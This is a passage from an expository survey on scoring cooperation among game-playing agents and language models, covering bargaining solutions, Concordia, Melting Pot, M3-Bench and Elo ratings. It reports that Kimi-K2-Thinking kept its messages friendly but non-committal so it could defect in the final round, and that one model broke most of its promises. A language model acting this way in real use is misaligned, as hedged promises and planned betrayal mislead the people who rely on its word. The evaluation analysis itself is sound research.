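The product ratio doesn't depend on units, and it never falls when one player gains at nobody's expense, provided the evaluator gives zero to any deal that leaves a player below the disagreement point. But different faults can produce the same score. A ratio of 0.64 could mean that the potters wasted four hours, that player 1 took nearly everything or that player 2 did. The ratio also changes little near its peak, where player 1 can raise his payoff by 20 per cent, from 10 to 12, while the score drops by only 4 per cent.

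Player 1's share shows which player gained more, but not how much either gained. At (2, 1), the potters leave 16 of the 20 hours empty, yet the shares match the target exactly. The evaluator could instead divide player 1's gain by his gain at the target, but player 1 would then get full marks at (10, 0), even though player 2 gets nothing.

AgenticPay's product term is a product ratio, since it divides the product of the two normalised gains by that product's maximum, 0.25. Each method loses information that another keeps, so reporting efficiency and division separately is safer. Liu and colleagues also plotted every deal and checked separately how close it came to the frontier and how evenly it divided the surplus.

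By this analysis, the models' agreements created on average between 57 and 67 per cent of the largest possible surplus. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within 5 percentage points of the frontier in 21.2 per cent of its agreements, the highest rate of the five models, compared with 14.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. But many of Claude's near-frontier deals were lopsided. The two models were almost level on deals that were both near the frontier and fair, at 8.5 per cent for Claude and 8.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, and no model exceeded 8.9 per cent. A deal counted as fair if the product of its normalised gains was at least 0.20, which is not a strict standard, since it allows a split of 72 to 28 when the parties create the whole surplus.

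### How much the choice of solution costs

Choosing a fairer target can lower the total payoff. In the division example, the payoffs add up to 20 at the utilitarian optimum, 15.6 at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, 15 at the Nash solution and 13.3 with equal gains. Adding the payoffs in this way assumes that the potters' units are comparable.

The difference was much smaller in *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (Shedlezki and Agmon, 2026), a study of route planning. Two agents travel across a map, each trying to get from its own start to its own destination as early as possible. Some places, such as a gate that takes time to open, cause a delay, which is shorter if both agents are there. An agent may therefore gain by taking a detour to meet the other, but it may also gain by leaving its partner early.

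Shedlezki and Agmon considered only pairs of routes that form a Nash equilibrium. They proved that every map has at least one such pair and gave a fast method for finding all the pairs worth considering. However, the best equilibrium may be slower for both agents than a plan that one of them would be tempted to abandon.

If a map has several equilibria, the agents have to choose one, and different equilibria may favour different agents. Shedlezki and Agmon treated this choice as a bargaining problem. An agent's payoff is the time it saves over its fastest solo route, and the disagreement point is the result when both take their solo routes. The agents can also agree on a lottery between equilibria, which lets them achieve any weighted average of the equilibrium payoffs in expectation.

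The researchers generated journeys on standard grid maps and applied four solutions to the journeys that had more than one equilibrium. The table gives the average travel time as a share of the solo route's time.

| Share of places where cooperating saves time | Utilitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.485 | 0.486 | 0.490 | 0.496 |
| 70% | 0.394 | 0.394 | 0.402 | 0.402 |
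| 80% | 0.335 | 0.334 | 0.340 | 0.343 |

The largest gap in any row is about 1 per cent of the solo time, far less than the variation between journeys, but the ranking by total travel time was consistent. The utilitarian solution always had the lowest total, as it must, and the egalitarian solution had one of the highest.

One likely reason for the small gaps is that the agents had few equilibria to choose from. Even when cooperation saved time at 80 per cent of places, a journey had an average of only 2.15 equilibria. The choice of solution may therefore still matter in games with a long frontier. The study does show that failing to coordinate can be worse than picking a less efficient solution. Once more than half of the places rewarded cooperation, the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best possible total widened sharply.

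### When competent agents follow different solutions

Two agents can each follow a defensible solution and still fail to agree. Suppose player 1 insists on his Kalai–Smorodinsky payoff of 11.1 and player 2 on her Nash payoff of 5. Their demands add up to 21.1 hours in a studio that is free for 20, so they sign no lease and both get nothing. A score based on payoffs would rate them the same as two players who had each demanded all 20 hours.

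Stastny and colleagues call this problem *normative disagreement*, a dispute over which principle to use when choosing between agreements that would benefit both sides. They illustrate it with an uneven version of the couple choosing a concert. Going to Bach together gives the partners 4 and 1, going to Stravinsky together gives them 2 each, and going to different concerts gives them nothing. Bach has the higher total, but Stravinsky is better for the worse-off partner. Tossing a coin between the two gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which is both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If one partner chooses the concert with the higher total and the other chooses the one with the higher minimum, they go to different concerts and both get nothing.

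Not every preference reflects a defensible principle. Suppose two players must choose between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second option has a lower total, gives the worse-off player less and is more unequal. Stastny and colleagues point out that no impartial welfare function, meaning one that treats the players alike, would rank it higher. An agent that insists on it is pursuing its own interest.

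To see whether the problem arises in practice, they trained agents on four games. Two of these, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game, have one obvious way to cooperate. The others were a repeated version of the uneven concert game and a modified coin game in which both players must step onto a shared coin together to collect it. Doing so every time gives the highest total payoff but benefits one player more. A fairer arrangement lets the other player sometimes collect a coin of its own.

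The researchers used two training methods. The first teaches an agent to account for how its behaviour affects what its partner learns, without giving it a principle of fairness. The second trains an agent to maximise a chosen welfare function and punish a partner that departs from this plan. In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated when they met. In the other two games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if both followed the same welfare function, and much worse if they followed different ones. Agents trained with the first method had the same trouble, because separate training runs settled on different concerts.

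In the modified coin game, agents also sometimes mistook a different principle of fairness for cheating, and punished a partner for collecting a coin that the partner's own welfare function allowed. An evaluator who counted punishments would have recorded these disagreements about fairness as responses to defection.

Since any single welfare function would have taken one side in these disputes, Stastny and colleagues scored each outcome by whichever function in a set W treated it most favourably:

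score(x) = max over w in W of [w(x) − w(d)] / [w* − w(d)]

Here x is the outcome, d is the outcome when cooperation fails, and w* is the highest value of the welfare function w. Both concerts score 1 if W contains the sum and the minimum, and evenings apart score 0. The method doesn't penalise an agent for following one accepted principle instead of another, but its fairness depends on what W contains. If W includes the sum, (20, 0) scores 1 in the division example, although player 2 receives nothing. In the dilemma example, exploitation still scores 0.75, for the same reason as in the rescaled joint surplus.

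A stricter evaluator could accept only agreements on the part of the frontier that lies between the bargaining solutions giving both players something. In the division example, player 2's payoff would have to be between 4.4 and 6.7. If talks fail, the evaluator could check whether each side's last offer was within that range. In the failed lease above, both offers were within the range, which distinguishes it from a breakdown caused by an extreme demand.

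Stastny and colleagues also made agents more flexible by giving them a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. When an agent detects that its partner is following a different function, it picks again at random from its own set, and it punishes only behaviour that fits no function in the set. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no function in common. Performance also improved substantially in the modified coin game, even when only one agent was flexible.

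But flexibility also makes an agent easier to exploit. If it accepts two principles and its partner accepts only one, they will end up using the partner's. Suppose player 2 in the potters' case accepts either her Nash payoff of 5 or her Kalai–Smorodinsky payoff of 4.4. Player 1 can then hold out for the solution that gives him 11.1. A ranking by own payoff would put the stubborn agent above the flexible one that made the agreement possible. If both had been stubborn, though, neither would have got anything, so an evaluator needs to test each agent with both stubborn and flexible partners.

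### When payoffs or the frontier are unknown

To calculate any of these solutions, an evaluator has to know what every agreement is worth to both players. Organisers of automated negotiation contests usually assign these payoffs themselves. In the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, which began in 2010, programs bargain over contracts with several terms, and each program has a private function that scores each contract. The organisers know both functions, so they can calculate the frontier and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. The early contests ranked programs by their own average payoff and used the solutions only to analyse the deals.

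AgenticPay uses assigned payoffs in the same way for language models. Because each contract term adds a set amount to each side's payoff, Liu and colleagues can find the largest possible surplus by choosing the best option for each term separately. The models don't know each other's payoffs, so a poor deal may result from a wrong guess about what the partner wants rather than unfairness. In the standard set-up, each model writes an estimate of its partner's limits before every message. Without this step, Qwen3-VL-32B's overall score fell from 30.9 to 27.4 in two-party tasks and from 23.2 to 17.5 in larger markets. Stastny and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their agents full knowledge of each other's rewards, which agents rarely have outside the laboratory.

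Even with assigned payoffs, an agreement in natural language can include terms that the score leaves out. In a small test, Liu and colleagues had a scripted buyer offer the full asking price but add an extreme condition in the message text, such as a right to refunds for a century. GPT-5.4 and Qwen both refused the offer. A seller that accepted would have earned a high score from the price, because the formula uses only the contract's structured terms, which had no field for such a condition.

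In open-ended conversations such as Concordia's, an evaluator could run many different agents and use the best results to estimate the frontier. Nash's solution then has a practical advantage, because it needs an accurate frontier only around the solution itself. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also needs each player's best payoff. If no run gave player 2 more than 6, the evaluator would set her target at 3.75 instead of 4.4. Future partners would then be held to too low a standard because earlier agents had bargained badly on her behalf.

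Errors in the payoffs are harder to detect. Suppose each extra pot is worth less to player 2 than the one before, so that her true payoff is the square root of the number in the example. She still prefers more hours to fewer, but the product of gains now peaks where player 1 gets 13.3 hours instead of 10, and her share falls from 10 hours to 6.7. An evaluator who knew only which leases she preferred couldn't distinguish the two cases. Under independence of units, doubling a player's payoffs or adding a constant to them leaves Nash's solution unchanged, but changing how quickly they level off can change it.

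Asking the agents what an agreement is worth to them gives them an incentive to lie. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, player 2 could raise her target from 4.4 to 5 by claiming to have clay for all 20 hours. If payoffs are this uncertain, an evaluator can still use two tests that need only each side's ranking of the options. A deal passes the first if both sides prefer it to no deal, and the second if an outside judge can't find a change that both would welcome. A deal can pass both tests and still be very one-sided, because neither measures how the gains are divided.

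## Scoring cooperative behaviour instead of payoffs

Every measure so far depends on payoffs, and many also require comparing one player's payoffs with another's. An evaluator can avoid this by scoring what agents do, such as contributing to a shared project or keeping a promise. The evaluator must then decide which actions count as cooperation.

### Choices between two options

Thomas Schelling's 1973 study of "binary choices with externalities" models situations in which each person picks one of two options, and their payoff depends only on that choice and on how many others cooperate. For example, a hockey player might leave off his helmet to see better, even if every player would prefer that they all wore one.

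Five neighbours have 10 units of money each, and each must decide whether to put all of it into a shared pool. The pool grows by 60 per cent and is then split equally among the five. The table shows what one neighbour ends up with.

| Number of others who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes | 3.2 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 12.8 | 16 |
| Keeps the money | 10 | 13.2 | 16.4 | 19.6 | 22.8 |

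Keeping the money always pays a player 6.8 more than contributing it, yet all five get 16 each if everyone contributes and only 10 each if nobody does. A graph of the two rows, called a Schelling diagram, also shows how large a group must be before cooperation pays. Four contributors get 12.8 each, more than the 10 they would get if nobody contributed, but three get only 9.6 each. Du and colleagues point out that dilemmas that need a larger group generally take more coordination to resolve.

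Here the cooperative option is obvious. *Translucent Players* (2014), a paper on why people cooperate in social dilemmas, gives a more general rule. It considers games with a single Nash equilibrium and a single outcome with the highest total payoff, where every player prefers that outcome to the equilibrium. A player cooperates by playing its part in the outcome with the highest total.

The rule works for the dilemma example but not for many other mixed-motive games. In the division example, the highest total is at (20, 0), so player 2 would have to give up the studio to count as cooperative. In a game of Chicken where each driver gets 2 if both swerve, and where a driver who goes straight gets 4 while one who swerves gets 0, the total is 4 either way, so the rule can't classify a driver who goes straight. Many choices also have more than two options. If the neighbours could contribute any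 amount, someone would have to decide whether 3 units out of 10 counts as cooperation.

### Concordia's share of cooperators

Concordia's formal scoring rule, which counts cooperators to avoid comparing welfare between players, builds on Schelling's simplification. Smith and colleagues classify strategies as cooperative or non-cooperative for each substrate. The focal agent's score then depends on the proportion of all players, including the background population, whose strategies are "jointly cooperative". In its simplest form, this is

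k / N

where k is the number of players who cooperate and N is the number of players.

This rule doesn't require comparing how much a wage rise matters to different striking workers, and doubling a player's payoffs doesn't change the score. In the dilemma example, mutual cooperation scores 1 and mutual defection scores 0. One-sided exploitation scores 0.5 if every cooperator counts, or 0 if "jointly" means that cooperation must be mutual. Either way, an agent can't raise its score by exploiting a cooperative partner.

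How much an agent can change this score, the share of players who cooperate, depends on its co-players. A visitor joining four residents who always cooperate can only raise the share from 0.8 to 1. If the residents cooperate only when everyone else does, the visitor can raise it from 0 to 1. The share also doesn't show how the players divide their gains.

The 2024 contest instead had a language model give each agent a numerical score based on the events in the simulation, and the organisers took these individual returns as measures of cooperation. They argued that defecting "typically" reduced both social welfare and the defector's own return.

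The organisers gave up the protection against exploitation when they switched to returns. An agent that defects against a partner who always cooperates lowers the share of cooperators but raises its own return. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the test scenarios contained many opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour. Scoring by returns also counts hard bargaining as cooperation. Contestants complained in a survey that the metrics, including the Elo ratings used to rank agents, sometimes didn't fit intuitive ideas of cooperation.

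With the contest's method, the organisers didn't have to label every free-form action as cooperative or not, but they still relied on a language model's judgement of what each outcome was worth.

### M3-Bench's indicators

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, combine measures of what agents do with ratings of what they say and how they explain their choices. The benchmark has 24 games in four groups of six:

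- **One-off games for two players**, such as the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken.
- **Longer relationships between two players**, such as a ten-round prisoner's dilemma or a loan that the borrower may not repay.
- **Group problems**, such as the neighbours' pool, in which players may contribute any whole number of units up to 10.
- **Games with hidden information**, such as simplified poker and an auction where the bidders can talk beforehand.

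Xie and colleagues tested 11 language models, several simple fixed strategies and 50 people. They told each model to maximise its own total payoff. In each round, the model sent a message if the game allowed it, chose an action and wrote a short rationale.

A program scores the actions. It calculates several indicators for each game, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, reverses those where a lower value is better, and takes a plain average. Three of the indicators in the benchmark's general list bear directly on exploitation and mutual gain:

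- The *exploitation rate* is how often an agent defects when its partner cooperates.
- *End-game defection* is how often it defects in the last few rounds, when its partner has little or no chance to respond.
- The *Pareto-improvement rate* is how often the outcome is a Pareto improvement.

The last of these doesn't appear in the scoring formula for any of the 24 games, and its definition doesn't name a baseline.

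The one-off prisoner's dilemma uses the payoffs from the dilemma example. Its formula averages the four indicators below. Efficiency is the total payoff divided by the highest possible total.

| Outcome | Agent cooperates | Agent doesn't exploit | Efficiency | Both cooperate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.71 |
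| Both defect | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Only the agent defects | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.21 |

The formula ranks exploitation last, whereas the agent's own payoff would rank it first. However, the published results don't fit the formula. An agent that always defects scores 0 on two of the four indicators, so it can't score above 50 on the benchmark's 100-point scale, but Xie and colleagues report a score of 61 for such an agent in this game. This discrepancy is a reason to treat the model scores with caution.

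### Ratings of reasoning and messages

Xie and colleagues used another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to judge the rationales and messages. It rates each rationale for motives such as mutual benefit, self-interest, punishment and deception. A rating of 0 means the rationale shows no sign of the motive, and 1 means the motive is explicit and bears on the decision. The judge also gives each message one of 15 labels, such as promise, threat or accusation, and rates qualities such as clarity and credibility.

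The next table shows average scores out of 100 for the games with hidden information, where the models differed most.

| Player | Actions | Stated reasoning | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| People | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 70.5 | 69.8 | 66.0 |

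GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did well in all four groups of games. Models built for extended reasoning, such as GPT-5 pro and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, received the highest ratings for their rationales but low ratings for their messages. Xie and colleagues call this "overthink-undercommunicate", and a score based only on actions would not show it.

These scores measure general skill as well as cooperation. In poker, for instance, the formula for actions favours bluffing with the worst card about a third of the time, as an equilibrium strategy does.

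Xie and colleagues also measure how closely the three scores match, using their standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1. Their conclusion that people are markedly more consistent than language models holds in poker, where people had the lowest figure (0.016), but not in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, where four models had lower figures than people's 0.029. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.012.

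A low standard deviation across an agent's scores for actions, reasoning and messages isn't evidence of honesty, because an agent that scored equally poorly on all three would have a standard deviation of 0. An agent that plays well but writes unclear messages would appear inconsistent even if it never said anything false.

### Cooperating with a defector

A simple cooperation rate favours agents that never defend themselves. In the one-off game above, an agent that cooperates with a defector scores 0.71, while one that defects against the same partner scores 0.33.

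The formula for the ten-round game is more sophisticated because it gives credit for retaliation. The table compares a constant cooperator with an agent that starts by cooperating and then copies its partner, each playing ten rounds against a constant defector. The formula also includes forgiveness, but this doesn't apply here because the defector never cooperates.

| Indicator | Constant cooperator | Copier |
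|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 1 | 0.10 |
| Retaliation after a defection | 0 | 1 |
| No defection in the last two rounds | 1 | 0 |
| Sticking to the same action | 1 | 0.89 |
| Efficiency | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| **Average** | **0.77** | **0.47** |

The constant cooperator still scores much higher, although it earns nothing and its partner earns 50. The copier earns 9 and limits its partner to 14. Smith and colleagues want cooperation to resist the spread of non-cooperative strategies, so the copier is the better cooperator by their own criteria. Measuring efficiency by the agent's own payoff would narrow the gap but not reverse the order.

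Xie and colleagues define another indicator that handles this case better. It is the probability that an agent cooperates after its partner cooperated, minus the probability that it cooperates after its partner defected. The copier scores 1, while constant cooperators and constant defectors both score 0. The ten-round game's formula does not include this indicator. Measuring it requires partners that sometimes cooperate and sometimes defect, because against a partner that always defects, the copier and a constant defector make the same moves from the second round on.

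Concordia's formal rule avoids part of this problem because it classifies strategies instead of single actions. The copier's strategy can count as cooperative even in a run where it mostly defects. But an evaluator who sees only that run can't tell which strategy the agent is following.

### Punishment that looks like defection

The same table shows how a behavioural score can count punishment as a failure to cooperate. The copier gets credit for retaliating, but each retaliation also lowers its cooperation rate, and those in the last two rounds count as end-game defection. The end-game indicator doesn't distinguish betraying a loyal partner from responding to nine earlier betrayals.

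In one of M3-Bench's group games, players vote on a minimum contribution and can then pay 1 unit to reduce another player's payoff. A player who punishes frequently gets a lower score, whether the target is a free rider or a generous contributor. This conflicts with the benchmark's ten-round game, where retaliation raises the score. It also conflicts with Concordia, which includes scenarios that require agents to discourage antisocial behaviour with appropriate sanctions.

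By recording what the target did beforehand, an evaluator can treat punishing free riders and punishing contributors as separate indicators with opposite signs. The severity of the punishment also matters, since an agent might respond to one small lapse by never cooperating again.

### Cooperation that harms a third party

M3-Bench includes a first-price auction in which four bidders with different private valuations may talk beforehand and agree to keep their bids low. Such an agreement is successful cooperation for the bidders, but it comes at the expense of the seller, who isn't one of the players.

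Collusion lowers the score under this formula, but a stable cartel raises it, as does bidding well below one's valuation. Suppose four bidders agree to bid almost nothing and let the one who values the item most win. They get no credit for avoiding collusion but nearly full marks on the other three indicators, for a score of about 0.75. Honest bidders following the standard equilibrium would bid three quarters of their valuations. Assuming full efficiency, they would score 0.56 if the evaluator counts the absence of a cartel as zero stability, or 0.75 if the evaluator leaves that indicator out. Honest bidders therefore score about the same as the cartel at best.

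The same difficulty arises in Concordia's strike scenario. Striking together counts as cooperation because higher wages benefit all the workers, but the boss, who has to pay those wages, is also a character in the story. Siding with the workers may be justified, but a count of cooperators can't show that it is. The designer makes that judgement when deciding whose cooperation to count. An evaluator could make this choice visible by reporting the effect on outsiders separately.

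### Promises and stated motives

M3-Bench also checks whether agents keep their word. The judge extracts commitments from an agent's messages, and a program compares them with its later actions:

1 − (broken commitments) / max(1, all commitments)

By this formula, Qwen-3-30B would score 0.06 for the mixed pairs in Wyse and colleagues' experiment, where it kept 6 of 102 promises. An agent that makes no promises scores 1. M3-Bench gives no credit for communication to an agent that could send messages but doesn't, so this mainly helps agents that send friendly messages without promising anything. The formula also gives every promise equal weight, so an agent that promises to cooperate in all ten rounds and defects only in the last scores 0.9, even if it planned the betrayal from the start.

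Xie and colleagues describe a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.1 in which Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. Its rationales had changed before then: the judge's rating for cooperative motives fell from 88 out of 100 in the first three rounds to 71 in rounds four to nine, while self-interest rose from 34 to 63. Kimi's messages stayed friendly but became less committal, so it could defect without breaking a clear promise. An evaluator who saw only the first nine actions would have called it highly cooperative.

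Reading the rationales therefore gave some warning, but what they reveal about Kimi's motives is less clear. The prompt told every model to maximise its own payoff and to explain why its chosen action would do so. A selfish rationale may therefore only reflect these instructions, which also imply defecting in the last round. The human players received an hourly wage, so game payoffs may have mattered less to them.

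A rationale may also fail to describe how the model reached its decision. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and say they rate only the quality and consistency of the stated reasoning. They argue that a mismatch is still worth reporting because a model that claims to want cooperation and then defects is hard to supervise, whatever caused the defection. That is a good reason to use rationales as warnings, but it doesn't justify treating the judge's ratings as measurements of motive.

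### How reliable are the judges?

The evidence on the judge's accuracy in M3-Bench comes from the benchmark's own developers. Three experts annotated a sample of 200 runs, and Xie and colleagues report "strong agreement" between the judge and the experts' consensus, but give no figure. Most disagreements concerned borderline types of message, not labels related to deception. Using a different judge model on a subset of runs produced the same main findings, and rewording the prompt changed the scores little.

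They do report a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for the 15 message labels, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But this measures agreement between two human annotators while they were developing the labels. It shows that people can apply the labels consistently, not that the judge applies them correctly. The judge also rates every item five times, which reduces random variation but can't correct an error it makes every time.

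Claude Opus 4.5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, and it had the highest average communication score in all four groups of games. Xie and colleagues found no statistically significant sign that the judge favoured models from its own developer. Still, an evaluator would be safer using a judge from a company with no model in the comparison.

Concordia's organisers also had a language model rate agents from 1 to 5 on ten traits, such as fairness, empathy and aggressiveness. Higher ratings correlated with higher returns, which Smith and colleagues took as a sign that cooperative behaviour often benefited agents. But the model worked from logs of what had happened, so it may have rated agents more favourably because they did well. The evaluation included no human judgements to support the ratings. An evaluator could rule out this bias by removing the final results from the logs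 and having both people and the model rate the same conversations.

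## Making scores comparable and ranking agents

A return or a cooperation rate describes how an agent did in one scenario. To compare agents in general, an evaluator has to combine results from many scenarios, which rarely use the same units. The evaluator can rescale the returns before averaging them, or record only which agent did better in each scenario. The choice of method can change which agent ranks first.

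### Two agents and four results

Suppose agent A scores 40 in one scenario and 8 in another, while agent B scores 50 and 6. B has the higher plain average, 28 against 24. But if the designer of the second scenario had awarded ten points per apple instead of one, A would have scored 40 and 80, and B 50 and 60. A would then lead by 60 to 55, although neither agent had played differently.

Normalisation removes this dependence on units by placing each return between two bounds:

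(return − lower bound) / (upper bound − lower bound)

The bounds can be the lowest and highest returns that the rules allow, or the worst and best returns that reference agents get when the evaluator runs them in the same scenario. Suppose that in the first scenario the rules allow returns from 0 to 100 and the reference agents' returns range from 30 to 50, while in the second both ranges are 0 to 10.

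| Method | Agent A | Agent B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 24 | 28 | B |
| Theoretical bounds | (0.40 + 0.80)/2 = 0.60 | (0.50 + 0.60)/2 = 0.55 | A |
| Reference agents | (0.50 + 0.80)/2 = 0.65 | (1.00 + 0.60)/2 = 0.80 | B |
| Scenarios won | 1 | 1 | Tie |

The ranking depends only on the distance between the bounds, because shifting both bounds by the same amount changes the two agents' scores equally. A's lead of 2 in the second scenario counts for 0.2, and B's lead of 10 in the first counts for 10 divided by the width of that scenario's range. The agents tie if that range is 50 wide, B wins if it is narrower, and A wins if it is wider. The choice of bounds therefore sets how much each scenario counts, as the weights P do in the Melting Pot formula.

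Theoretical bounds follow from the rules, so they stay the same from one contest to the next, but an agent may be unable to reach them. In the dilemma example, where payoffs run from 0 to 5, two agents that always cooperate score only 0.6. Bounds based on reference agents reflect how real agents perform, but they depend on which agents the evaluator picked.

Counting wins needs no bounds, but the result can depend on which other agents take part. Suppose a third agent, C, gets returns of 45 and 5. B now finishes first and second, while A finishes third and first. B has the better average position, although neither A's nor B's returns have changed.

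### Reference agents in Melting Pot

Agapiou and colleagues used two reference agents to mark the ends of the Melting Pot scale. The random agent picks actions by chance, regardless of its observations. The exploiter trains directly on a single test scenario, including its background population, to maximise its own return. It gets as much training as the agents under test.

An exploiter learns whatever strategy gives it the highest payoff against its partners. With some partners that strategy is cooperation, so an exploiter doesn't necessarily leave its partners worse off, despite its name. The next table applies this scale to long runs of the dilemma example against the three partners from the earlier comparison. The last two columns give each focal agent's payoff and normalised score.

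| Partner | Random agent | Exploiter | Constant defector | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the last move | 2.25 | 3 | 1, scores −1.67 | 3, scores 1 |
| Always cooperates | 4 | 5 | 5, scores 1 | 3, scores −1 |
| Always defects | 0.5 | 1 | 1, scores 1 | 1, scores 1 |
| **Average score** | | | **0.11** | **0.33** |

The constant defector and the copier tie on raw payoff at 2.33, but the copier leads after normalisation. This is because the range is narrower against a partner that copies (0.75) than against one that always cooperates (1), so the same difference in payoff changes the score more. But with a partner that always cooperates, the copier scores −1 for full mutual cooperation, which is lower than even the random agent, because the random agent defects half the time.

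The reference agents didn't always mark the ends of the scale as Agapiou and colleagues had intended. They list 16 scenarios in which the exploiter did no better than the random agent, and they repaired five of these by training a different type of exploiter. In one cooking scenario, the random agent did better than every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of competent co-players.

A very bad reference agent can also make every other agent look good. In the game Coins, the random agent had a large negative return. Agents that settle into mutual defection usually get about zero, and mutual cooperators get much more. If the bounds were −90 and 10, for example, mutual defection at 0 would score 0.9. All the trained agents scored well in Coins, but Agapiou and colleagues watched them play and found that none had learned to cooperate.

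### A correction during the contest

Under the published scoring rule of the 2023 Melting Pot contest, the worst baseline in each scenario scored 0 and the best scored 1, whichever agents those were. AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, explained that a team could score below 0 by doing worse than the worst baseline, or above 1 by doing better than the best.

Part-way through the contest, the organisers noticed that the leaderboard was using different bounds from the published ones. According to AIcrowd's *Evaluation Score Update*, the software had always used the exploiter as the upper bound and the random agent as the lower one. In most scenarios these were also the best and worst baselines, but in some they weren't. The organisers switched to the published rule and told participants they expected the scores to change by a common factor and the ranking to stay about the same.

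That expectation was reasonable for a small change, but it wasn't guaranteed, because the correction widened the range in some scenarios and not in others, which changes how much each scenario counts. Suppose the exploiter had set the upper bound of 50 in A and B's first scenario, but another baseline had returned 90. The corrected range would be 30 to 90. B's average would fall from 0.80 to 0.47 and A's from 0.65 to 0.48, which would put A ahead.

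The old rule could also have failed outright, because it divided by the difference between the exploiter's score and the random agent's. That difference would be negative or close to zero in one of the contest's practice scenarios, the version of Cleanup in which free riders visit the focal agents. Agapiou and colleagues list it among the scenarios where the exploiter did no better than the random agent.

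The contest's averaging also gave scenarios different weights. AIcrowd averaged the scores within each substrate and then across the four substrates. In the practice phase, Cleanup had nine scenarios and the berry-growing game Allelopathic Harvest had three, so each Allelopathic Harvest scenario counted three times as much as each Cleanup scenario.

Because scores had no upper limit, a team could make up for poor scores with one very good one. For example, a team that scores 3.0 in one substrate and 0.2 in the other three averages 0.9 and beats a team that scores 0.8 in all four. Eight of the 23 teams in the final evaluation averaged more than 1. Trivedi and colleagues concluded afterwards that ranking teams by their scores in each substrate would have kept any team from winning by excelling in only a few. When they recalculated the scores without the best and worst quarters of the runs,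 the team ranking held, but the gaps between teams were smaller.

### The Concordia contest

The Concordia contest of 2024 used theoretical bounds to rescale its scores and Elo ratings, originally designed for chess, to rank its agents. It attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Besides the fruit merchants and the striking workers, it had three other substrates:

- In *Reality Show*, contestants talk and then choose their moves in a series of small games, such as the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken.
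- In *Pub Coordination*, friends who prefer different pubs try to end up in the same one, and a pub may unexpectedly be closed.
- In *State Formation*, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to win over their own villagers.

Every agent ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Teams wrote only the program around it, which decides, for example, what the agent remembers and what it asks the model before acting. The organisers also limited how many times an agent could call the model at each step. These rules kept richer teams from buying an advantage, and they mean the ranking compares programs built around one model.

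Teams had two months to test their agents on public scenarios before the organisers ran the final versions on 14 held-out ones. In their analysis, Smith and colleagues rescaled each return using the lowest and highest values possible in that scenario. They replaced any score of minus infinity with the theoretical minimum, because one such value would have made an agent's average meaningless.

The mean score was 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005. Results varied widely between scenarios, and in one the mean was close to 0.9. Smith and colleagues saw considerable room for progress, but the mean doesn't show how much, because an agent's co-players may keep it from reaching the theoretical maximum. The mean is also weak evidence about current models, since Gemma 2 9B was a small model even in 2024.

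Some agents may have been overfitted to the public scenarios, as several participants reported much higher scores there than in the final test. Participants also complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model during the contest, which made earlier results hard to compare with later ones.

Smith and colleagues compared the agents with a simple baseline called the rational agent, using a statistical model that accounts for differences in difficulty between scenarios. Only five agents did clearly better than the baseline. Most of the others did about as well or significantly worse.

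### Elo ratings

Arpad Elo designed his system to rate chess players. Each player has a rating r, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often player i will beat player j:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

Two players with equal ratings are each expected to win half their games against each other, and a player with a 200-point lead is expected to win 76 per cent. After each game, a player's rating changes by a fixed number, often 32, times the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the player's predicted chance of winning. If two players both start at 1500, the winner moves to 1516 and the loser to 1484.

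Elo can rank agents that never play together if the evaluator counts the higher return in the same scenario as a win. This avoids adding returns from different scenarios. Smith and colleagues chose Elo partly because the substrates' randomised settings made raw scores hard to compare, and partly because it is simple and widely used.

However, one number per agent can't describe a cycle. In rock, paper, scissors, all three moves get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even contest between paper and rock, even though paper always wins. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) reports a cycle among three Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version in 70 per cent of games. The second version beat a program called Zen every time, but Zen beat the first version in 60 per cent of games. Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. An extended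 rating with two extra numbers per program predicted all three correctly.

Copies of an agent can also distort Elo ratings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55 per cent of the time, B beats C 52 per cent of the time, and A beats C 90 per cent of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63 per cent of the time, because results against the copies outweigh the games between A and C. Contests may well include near-copies. In the Melting Pot contest, most teams started from the same baseline code.

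### Scenarios as voters

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each scenario as a voter that ranks the agents by how well they did. A voting rule then combines the rankings. This method needs no common unit, but it needs a way to deal with cycles, which different voting rules handle differently.

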